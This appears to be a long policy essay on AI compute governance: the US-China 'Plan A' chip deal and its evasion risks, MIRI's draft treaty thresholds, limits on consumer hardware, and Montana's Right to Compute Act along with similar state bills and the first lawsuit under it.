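Accounts of Plan A differ on how many chips could stay hidden. Hamamoto reports that in the scenario, each side is confident after a year that the other is hiding no more than about 1 per cent of AI compute. Sales records do not account for about 1 per cent, mostly because smugglers kept no customer lists and owners scrapped old chips. Satellite images then reveal half of the missing chips, and governments offer cash and amnesty for the rest. Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* says the two countries could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips, leaving 1.5 per cent untraced.

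Both figures assume that most chips sit in data centres too large to hide, that Nvidia, TSMC and other companies hand over their customer records, and that the Chinese government helps. Without that help, 1 per cent would be very hard to reach. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* gives one estimate of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, about 12 million H100-equivalents. One per cent of that is 120,000, which is less than CNAS's median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024 alone. The Chinese government could find many of the smuggled chips if it meant to keep the deal, but if it meant to cheat, it would probably start with them, since nobody else knows where they are.

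The threshold of 2,800 H100-equivalents implies a world total of about 280 million by the time of the deal, so 1 per cent would be 2.8 million. At 40 per cent of full speed, these hidden chips could repeat Grok 4's training run in about five days. But if the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year until mid-2029, a frontier run will need 625 times as much computing as Grok 4's and would take the hidden chips almost nine years.

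Alexander says the AI Futures Project calculates that a secret Chinese programme with 1.5 per cent of compute would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That seems plausible if algorithms improve gradually, but if the programme found a method that needed a tenth of the computing, the nine years would shrink to under 11 months. When a reader raised this in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, the reply was that such sudden jumps have been rare at much less than frontier scale. That record is somewhat reassuring, but it comes from a period when companies could usually buy more chips and had less reason to look for ways to do without them.

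The deal could also collapse. Alexander considers this the biggest risk of going too slowly, and cites arms control as an example. The United States and Russia kept nuclear limits under START and its successor for decades, but suspended the arrangement in 2023 and let it expire in 2026. With a hypothetical 5 per cent chance of collapsing each year, a deal made in 2029 would have a 57 per cent chance of lasting until 2040. At 10 per cent a year, the chance would be 31 per cent.

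Five of the authors put the chance that governments carry out Plan A at between 3 and 15 per cent. Assuming the United States tries it from early 2029, Eli Lifland, one of the five, gives a 72 per cent chance of avoiding a takeover by AI with harmful goals and a 42 per cent chance of what he calls a great future. The remaining 28 per cent is the chance he gives to a takeover, which could happen even while the deal holds, so it is not an estimate of how likely the deal is to fail. Lifland says he is not confident in the precise numbers.

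The longer the deal lasted, the more dangerous its collapse would be. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that companies and countries would spend the 2030s accumulating chips and learning about software techniques that the deal banned them from using. A country that broke the deal could start using those techniques almost at once, and Forethought thinks it might have superintelligence within a week. Each side would be tempted to cheat first for fear that the other was about to cheat. Kill switches and vulnerable data centres are meant to remove that temptation, but they would have to work within days, against a government that had planned for them.

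### The MIRI draft agreement

In November 2025, researchers at MIRI published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which includes the full text of an example treaty. The treaty would limit training at a much lower level than any law in force and require monitoring of every cluster of AI chips above the equivalent of 16 H100s.

| Training run | Treatment under the draft | Time needed on 16 H100s at 40 per cent of full speed |
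|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No report | Up to 18 days |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Report in advance and accept monitoring | 18 days to 5 years |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | More than 5 years |

For further training of an existing model, the ban starts at 10²³ FLOP. Training DeepSeek's V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than three times the main limit of 10²⁴, and training Grok 4 took 500 times that limit. One good gaming card would need over 300 years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so the training limit would hardly affect someone experimenting at home.

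The cluster limit affects many more people. Sixteen H100s cost between $480,000 and $640,000, at $30,000 to $40,000 each. It takes fewer of the newer chips to reach the limit. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026) lists one with 288 gigabytes of memory and a speed score of 60,000, which makes it equivalent to almost four H100s. Five of these would exceed the limit, for a total of $250,000 if each cost $50,000. A hospital with eight H100s would be well under the limit, but replacing them with eight of the new chips would put it well over.

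Gaming cards reach the same total more cheaply. A card just below the 4,800 score in the 2023 export rule is about 30% as fast as an H100, so 53 of them match 16 H100s and would cost $106,000 at $2,000 each. An internet café with 60 gaming PCs would be over the limit if gaming cards counted. Counting only chips designed for AI would exempt the café, but it would also exempt a warehouse full of gaming cards used to train a model.

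Plan A restarts training after about a year, whereas the MIRI agreement would hold development back until superintelligence can be built safely. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists tools for a complete stop, including kill switches, limits on the links between chips, and outside checks on what data centres are doing. Much of the disagreement is about how long two rivals would keep to a halt. The AI Futures Project has some sympathy for a complete halt and says it might even be better than Plan A. But it expects a halt to collapse within about a decade, and by then researchers would have learned less about making AI safe because they had no better models to study.

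### Phones, laptops and gaming cards

Plan A mainly regulates AI chips, but enough ordinary computers could in principle do the same work. Alexander reports the group's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers. The following reconstruction of that estimate uses round numbers.

1. Suppose there are 5 billion smartphones, each doing 2 trillion operations a second, and 2 billion computers averaging 5 trillion. Each group can do 10²² operations a second, so together they can do 2 × 10²².
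2. In 100 days, they could do about 1.7 × 10²⁹ operations at full speed.
3. Grok 4's run took 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which is only 0.3 per cent of that.
4. To get from 0.3 per cent to Plan A's 5 to 10 per cent, the devices have to run at 3 to 6 per cent of full speed on average.

Such a low speed is plausible. Training a model with 500 billion weights takes about 8,000 gigabytes of memory, so at least a thousand phones with 8 gigabytes each would have to share a single copy of the model and keep exchanging results over home internet connections. Data centres do this over links thousands of times faster. Some training methods need less frequent communication, but they only help when each site can hold a whole copy, which a phone can't. Alexander says the largest successful decentralised run so far was about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale, and it used proper AI chips.

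Five per cent of these devices is 350 million, too many for any government to borrow in secret. Hidden AI chips are a much bigger worry, because the 2.8 million that Plan A might miss would do more useful training than all the phones and computers in the reconstruction combined.

The group worries that an AI-driven economic boom could flood the world with consumer electronics. If production looks likely to reach about twice today's level, the group suggests a cap-and-trade scheme, a redesign of consumer chips so that they can't train AI, or both. Under cap-and-trade, a government limits total production, and manufacturers buy and sell permits to produce a share of it. Without a boom, Alexander expects production to reach that level in the mid-2030s. He says nobody would need a licence for a laptop, because buyers would just pay a higher price. The cap would presumably have to be set in computing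 power, since a phone that is twice as fast adds as much computing power as two old ones.

But better algorithms could quickly undermine such a cap. The table starts from 7 per cent of today's devices and shows how many devices would be needed to train a model as good as the current best if the computing required fell by a factor of three each year, or by a factor of only 1.5.

| Years from now | Threefold improvement a year | 1.5-fold improvement a year |
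|---|---|---|
| 0 | 490 million devices | 490 million devices |
| 2 | 54 million | 218 million |
| 5 | 2 million | 65 million |
| 10 | About 8,300 | 8.5 million |

At the faster rate, a large company's laptops might be enough within ten years. Doubling the number of devices in the world helps a would-be cheat no more than eight months of fast algorithmic progress or 20 months of slow progress would, so a cap on consumer hardware would gain little time by itself. If the dangerous model is well beyond today's best and needs 100 times as much computing, every date in the fast column moves about four years later, and every date in the slow column moves more than 11 years later.

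A reader made a similar objection when the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* was posted on a discussion forum. The reader argued that governments should restrict what researchers can publish, because a published method might be so efficient that modest hardware is enough. The group replied that this would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks and that restricting speech is generally bad, though it was open to stricter measures if there were political support and a way to limit the harm. Plan A instead tries to steer developers towards using more chips rather than inventing better algorithms, because a government can switch off a data centre but can't take back an idea once people know it.

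Under the plan, publishing all research lets outsiders catch dangerous work and prevents one company from pulling ahead, but it also gives every improvement to anyone with hidden chips. Publication reduces the reward for inventing better methods, since competitors get them too. This might slow progress from threefold a year to something like 1.5-fold, but that figure is a guess, and the boundary between registered chips and ordinary computers depends on it.

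### Good at games, bad at training

A redesigned consumer chip would have to be poor at training AI models while still rendering games well. A manufacturer couldn't remove support for the arithmetic that training needs, because games use it too, but it could slow training in other ways.

It could leave out the special units that multiply whole grids of numbers at once. With 16-bit numbers, an RTX 4090 does about 165 trillion operations a second on these units and about 83 trillion on its ordinary ones. Removing the special units would therefore cut its speed roughly in half, or by more for training that uses 8-bit numbers. But modern games use the same units to sharpen images, and phones use similar ones to improve photographs.

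Reducing a card's memory would hurt training more than it hurts games. At 16 bytes per weight, a card with 8 gigabytes can train a model with at most 500 million weights. Many games run well on such a card, though the newest ones increasingly need more. A manufacturer could also limit how fast the card sends data back to the rest of the computer, since games send very little that way. At 1 gigabit a second, sending the corrections for those 500 million weights would take 8 seconds after every step. That would severely slow training in a warehouse full of gaming cards, but it would make little difference to training spread across millions of scattered computers, whose internet connections are often already slower than that.

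These changes would work without the chip having to recognise training, which a design modelled on Nvidia's mining limiter would struggle to do. Combined, they might make consumer chips ten times worse at training, but algorithmic progress at the faster rate would make up for that in about two years. They would also make it harder to run a downloaded model at home, because inference uses the same units and also needs plenty of memory. A chip can therefore be good at graphics and fairly poor at training, but probably not incapable of it, and owners who never meant to train anything would lose some of the chip's current uses.

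### Controlled medicines and surveillance

Several readers called Plan A an Orwellian dystopia. Alexander replies that its chip rules resemble the American rules for controlled medicines such as Xanax and Adderall. Factories and pharmacies register and accept inspections, and pharmacies record each sale in a database that doctors can consult. He concedes that the medicine rules create a lot of paperwork and occasional severe shortages, but a month's supply of Xanax costs $14 and most people hardly notice the system.

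He guesses that Plan A would raise the price of AI chips by a few per cent. Computing gets about 30 per cent cheaper every year, so the usual fall in prices would cancel a 5 per cent rise in about seven weeks. He also guesses that regulation of the chip industry would go from about as strict as in the average American industry to stricter than in 95 per cent of them. A chip expert he consulted expected a bigger jump, from the 20th percentile to the 95th.

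The comparison with Xanax works well for factories and warehouses, but less well for the halting software. That software would let either of two governments stop every chip from working, while a patient who has bought a pill needs no further permission to take it. Chips in data centres also run other people's businesses, so halting them could shut down a bank or a hospital's records system as well as a training run.

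Alexander points out that Americans already accept a lot of monitoring. The January 2026 rule on H200 sales requires customer checks and laboratory tests, and he noticed no protest about it. That rule covers exports to China, though, while Plan A would also cover American companies buying American chips to use at home. His more telling example is OpenAI, which banned a user over violent messages months before that person killed eight people in Canada. About a dozen employees reportedly debated at the time whether to alert the police. Plan A would have consumer AI services keep no record of conversations, so it would reduce this kind of surveillance.

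A different objection, raised in the essay "Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe", is that a power strong enough to prevent one permanent disaster could cause another, such as a dictatorship that nobody can remove. A government able to halt any data centre could halt those of its political opponents. If every country had joined the system, those opponents would have nowhere else to take their work.

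Alexander answers that doing nothing carries the same danger. If one company wins the race to superintelligence, its owners or its government could end up with more power than any chip inspector. Plan A would spread that power among many companies and give two rival governments a veto. This is a good reply if a government adopts the whole plan. Alexander doubts that it would, and warns that a less idealistic government could ban open weights and skip the rule that makes companies publish their research. The ban would be much easier to pass because the leading developers would gain from it, while the publication rule would hurt them.

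### Half of a deal

Supporters and critics of Plan A can agree that chips should be visible without knowing who would decide how the chips may be used. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* praises the plan's openness about how developers train AI, but objects that it is only half a deal because it has no procedures for making decisions.

Alexander says the United States and China would raise the ceiling on AI abilities together, at the same rate. But in 2033, American officials might think the next generation of models is safe while Chinese officials don't. If both countries must agree, the ceiling stays where it is and the Americans have a reason to leave the deal. If either can raise it alone, it restricts neither country. A majority vote, like the one FlexHEG's designers suggest for updating their devices, can't settle a dispute between two members. Other countries couldn't break the tie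 because they would join only as what Alexander calls "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers".

In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the AI Futures Project answers the claim that the plan fixes too much in advance and leaves too little room for trial and error by saying the exact opposite is true. It accuses Krier of misrepresenting the proposal but calls the criticisms by Tom Davidson, Richard Ngo and the blogger 1a3orn constructive. The dispute with Krier is partly about how to read the plan's scenario, which looks rigid because it specifies events up to 2040, even if the people in it keep changing their minds.

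The group has since changed its proposed order. In August 2026 it suggested that the United States might regulate its own companies first and seek agreement with China afterwards, Hamamoto reports. Its options included a temporary pause on more capable models and a rule that companies use perhaps 70 per cent of their compute to serve customers. Starting at home would be much easier, and slower American progress would leave Chinese developers with less to copy. But until China joined, the US government would regulate its companies without the rival inspectors and Chinese veto that are supposed to keep it honest.

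## Laws that protect a right to compute

Plan A would give governments new powers over chips, but legislators in several American states want to limit those powers. In April 2025 Montana became the first state to pass a law protecting a "right to compute". State senator Daniel Zolnikov sponsored it, and Governor Greg Gianforte signed it on 16 April, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker*.

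### What the Montana law requires

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires state and local government restrictions on people's ability to own or use computing resources for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". This standard closely resembles strict scrutiny, the toughest test US courts apply to laws limiting constitutional rights.

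Suppose a town bans home computers that draw more than two kilowatts because it fears fires. Normally, an owner who challenged the ban would have to show that it was unreasonable. Under the act, the town would have to show that such machines cause fires and that a milder rule, such as a wiring inspection, would not prevent the fires.

The act defines computational resources as "any tools, technologies, systems, or infrastructure" that help to process, store or transmit information. That covers a pocket calculator, a downloaded model and a data centre. A compelling interest is one "of the highest order in protecting the public" that less restrictive means cannot achieve. The act gives four examples, which are requiring risk policies for critical infrastructure, addressing fraud, protecting people from harmful deepfakes, and dealing with nuisances caused by data centres. Governments can argue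 for others. An earlier draft would have accepted only interests in public health or safety.

The act's test applies to a restriction "which infringes on citizens' fundamental rights to property and free expression", a phrase that could cause trouble for owners. A court could read it as a description of every restriction on computing, or as a condition the owner has to prove first. The act's findings support the first reading, since they apply the test to "any restrictions".

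The act also imposes a duty on anyone who uses AI to control critical infrastructure, such as part of a power grid. They must write a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of a recognised standard, or already have a plan that meets federal requirements. They can write the policy after they start using the system, and the act sets no deadline or penalty. The duty covers only AI that makes or substantially influences a "consequential decision", which the act does not define.

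Zolnikov's original bill would have required a way to shut such systems down, but the legislature removed that requirement. Some supporters have missed the change. For example, *Right to compute moves forward in other states*, from the Mackinac Center, a Michigan think tank, still lists a shutdown mechanism and an annual review among the law's requirements.

The Frontier Institute, a Montana think tank, promoted the law, and the state senate approved it unanimously. Critics warn that such laws could mainly help large corporations by making it harder for states and cities to regulate AI projects, according to Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket*. Montana's act applies the same test to protect a family's laptop and a technology company's data centre, though the family is much less likely to need the protection.

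### The first lawsuit

The first company known to have used the act in court is CubCloud AI. It has 18 employees and runs an 850-square-foot data centre in an industrial part of Missoula, according to Yellowstone Public Radio's *A new fight begins over data centers in Montana* (2026). In October 2026 the city council widened its definition of a data centre to stop such facilities from expanding within the city. CubCloud sued in state court the next month, with support from the Frontier Institute and lawyers from the Goldwater Institute, an Arizona group that hopes the case will set a precedent for other states.

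CubCloud argues that the ordinance is too broad. MTPR's *Missoula AI company sues city over data center regulations* (2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Joshua Rhines, accepts strict regulation of much larger data centres but wants the city to treat small local businesses differently. The city attorney, Ryan Sudbury, replies that the act does not let data-centre companies "locate wherever they please".

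If the court applies the test, CubCloud seems to have the better case. The city can cite preventing nuisances as a compelling interest, but a limit on noise or electricity use would prevent them without stopping a company whose machines caused none. The city's best chance is to persuade the court that the test doesn't apply, because a zoning rule restricts where people may run computers but still lets people own and use them. News outlets had reported no ruling by early December 2026.

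The act does not stop a government from adopting a restriction, and a court will examine one only if somebody sues. In July 2026 Missoula County halted all construction and expansion of data centres for a year after a company proposed one drawing up to 29 megawatts, according to Drew's *Montana counties take different approaches to data center regulation*. A one-year halt may end before a court rules on it.

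### Bills in other states

The Montana law is nearly identical to a model bill from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), according to Gizmodo. ALEC drafts bills that legislators in any state can copy. Broadband Breakfast's *American Legislative Exchange Council Releases State Artificial Intelligence Policy Toolkit* (2026) reports that ALEC included this bill in a set of seven model policies on AI released in March 2026.

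| State | Proposal | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Montana | SB 212 | Law since April 2025 |
| New Hampshire | CACR 6, a constitutional amendment | House rejected it in January 2026 |
| New Hampshire | HB 1124 | Passed the House, but the Senate sent it for further study in May 2026 and it did not become law |
| Ohio | HB 392 | A House committee approved an amended version in June 2026, but the full House had not passed it by August |
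| South Carolina | H. 4657 | Introduced in January 2026 and sent to committee |
| Idaho | A similar bill | Failed in committee |

New Hampshire's proposed constitutional amendment provided that individuals' right to use computing resources "shall not be infringed", with no exception for a compelling interest. A committee opposed it 17 to 0, according to FastDemocracy's *relating to the right to compute*. The state's other proposal, HB 1124, was an ordinary bill that used Montana's test and got as far as a Senate vote, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026). Legislators may have preferred an ordinary law because they could repeal it later.

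New Hampshire's next House will have a Democratic majority, and legislators have already requested nearly 20 bills on AI, according to *New Hampshire legislators seek to regulate AI one issue at a time* (2026). Most of the bills would regulate particular uses of AI, and a right to own computers would not necessarily prevent such regulation.

Ohio's bill would bind state agencies and local governments but not the legislature. It would apply to both existing and new local rules, which voters have recently supported. *Lame duck data center legislation?* (Henry, 2026) reports that all 18 Ohio communities that voted in November 2026 on curbing or banning data centres chose to do so, and that the state had more than 100 moratoriums in force in September. The bill will lapse at the end of the year unless both chambers pass it.

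### A county, Congress and a manufacturer

How much the Montana law protects an owner depends on who imposes the control.

Suppose Missoula County required a permit for any private cluster above 16 H100s, the level at which MIRI's draft treaty would start monitoring. The county would probably lose in a court challenge. It could reasonably call preventing an AI catastrophe a compelling interest, but it would struggle to show that the permit was necessary, because a developer could put the same chips over the border in Idaho. It would also have to explain why a much higher limit would not be enough.

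An owner would have a weaker case if the state legislature imposed the same limit, because a legislature can override its own earlier laws. The owner would have to argue that Montana's constitution protects the right to compute. The act's findings claim that it does, but the courts would decide that question independently.

If Congress passed the bill that Foster plans for 2027 and advanced chips needed a federal licence to run, the Montana law would not protect their owners. Under the US Constitution's Supremacy Clause, a valid federal law overrides any conflicting state law, as the Montana law explicitly acknowledges. The Montana law also restricts only state and local governments. Owners could still challenge the licence requirement under the Constitution, but Congress has broad power over goods sold across state lines.

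States can sometimes weaken a federal law by refusing to help enforce it. For example, shops in Montana openly sell cannabis although federal law forbids it, partly because there are too few federal agents to close them all. Refusing to help would be much less effective against a federal licensing rule for chips, because a chip that needs an operating licence checks the licence itself, and the federal government would not need state police to enforce the rule.

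Montana's act does not protect against a manufacturer's lock. Nvidia and Apple are not government bodies, so they don't have to show a compelling interest before restricting what a customer's device can do. The act also does not change intellectual property law, and Montana could not override section 1201, the federal ban on breaking digital locks.

The act might even help manufacturers, because its definition of computational resources includes software, platforms and services. If Montana ordered Apple to allow other app stores on iPhones, Apple could argue that the state was restricting how Apple uses its own platform. The act doesn't rule out this argument, though a court might well reject it.

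Right-to-repair laws show that states can impose duties on manufacturers. Colorado requires them to provide the parts, tools, software and instructions needed to repair wheelchairs, farm equipment and consumer electronics, according to Thubron's *Colorado's landmark right-to-repair law faces pushback from tech giants*. Cisco and IBM have backed a bill to exempt certain information technology equipment used in critical infrastructure, and critics say its wording could cover servers in general. Eight states have passed repair laws of some kind, but enforcement is "nonexistent", according to Techdirt's *‘Right To Repair’ State Laws Continue To Surge, But Enforcement Remains Nonexistent* (2026). Right-to-compute laws demand less of manufacturers than repair laws do, since none requires them to unlock anything.

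### What a buyer owns

*The End of Ownership* (2016), by the law professors Aaron Perzanowski and Jason Schultz, describes how sellers keep control of things people think they have bought. People can lend, resell or keep a paper book they buy, but when they buy a digital copy they often get only a licence. Sellers have argued that such licences let them restrict or delete what they sold.

Doctorow argued that a general-purpose computer can't block some programs without software its owner can't remove. Vipra's essay *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls*, in Oxford's *St Antony's International Review*, applies this argument to AI chips. Vipra is more concerned with how the people who control that software could harm competition.

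Suppose a start-up buys 1,000 chips outright for $30 million. It can train any model it likes and sell the chips when better ones appear. A second start-up pays the same price for chips that need a new licence from the manufacturer every year. If the manufacturer triples the fee in the second year, the second start-up has to pay it or lose the use of its chips. The manufacturer could also forbid resale, or refuse a licence to a company that competes with one of its best customers.

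The second start-up could have bought from somebody else if there had been several good suppliers, but Nvidia dominates the market for data-centre graphics chips. Its ban on using gaming cards in data centres already pushes businesses towards its more expensive products. Vipra argues that whoever controls the chips in such a market can determine how companies and universities train AI, which is bad for new competitors and innovation.

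Vipra also argues that opponents have to act before such locks exist. Programmers who disliked commercial operating systems could write a free one, but making a rival chip takes enormous sums and access to closely guarded designs.

The argument is convincing when the manufacturer holds the keys and sets the terms. It is weaker when a regulator issues licences under published rules, because the manufacturer then can't use the licences to raise prices or exclude a competitor. Vipra calls the resulting restrictions "entirely arbitrary", but that would not fairly describe a cap that applied equally to every developer. Vipra would presumably reply that governments have favourites too, and that in practice the regulator would be American while many of the owners would not be.

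### Safeguards for owners

A high compute threshold would protect most individuals from controls on training. Barkley and Chinault, of the Abundance Institute, a group that campaigns for right-to-compute laws, imagine a family who need the state's permission to run a powerful home server. They cite California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill would have imposed safety duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, an amount of computing that would take a good graphics card about 32,000 years. Barkley and Chinault concede that the bill targeted only the largest developers, but they object that it would have set a precedent for lower thresholds.

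This worry has some basis. If better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take about 4 × 10²³ FLOP five years from now. A company with 100 H100s running at 40 per cent of full speed could train it in four months. A regulator who wanted to keep controlling models of that ability would have to lower the threshold enough to cover that company. Requiring the legislature to vote on each reduction would at least make the change public.

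Judicial review would let an owner challenge a refusal to renew a chip's operating licence. Supporters of right-to-compute laws want the government to carry the burden of proof in court, but for these licences a quick ruling may matter more. If the chip slows down while the case is pending, a start-up could go bankrupt before it wins. The government's order against Claude Fable 5 lasted only 18 days, and no court ruled on it. Owners would have better protection if their licences renewed automatically until a judge approved a refusal, although a dangerous training run could then continue for longer.

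A sunset clause would make the controls expire on a set date unless legislators renewed them. Section 1201, by contrast, has a permanent ban with exemptions that expire. But if a licensing law expired and its regulator closed, locked chips already sold would keep checking for licences that nobody issued. To prevent this, the law would have to make the regulator issue permanent licences before it closed. Smugglers could also store chips until the expiry date.

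Legislators could also confine controls to data-centre chips, as the Chip Security Act does. This would exempt the family with a home server, unless the server contained such a chip. But enough gaming cards can do the same work, so a regulator who found warehouses full of them would want to extend the controls. The exemption would also do little for competition, because the start-ups and universities in Vipra's argument need data-centre chips. A university with 64 H100s would gain more from a high threshold and a rule barring the manufacturer from setting the licence terms.
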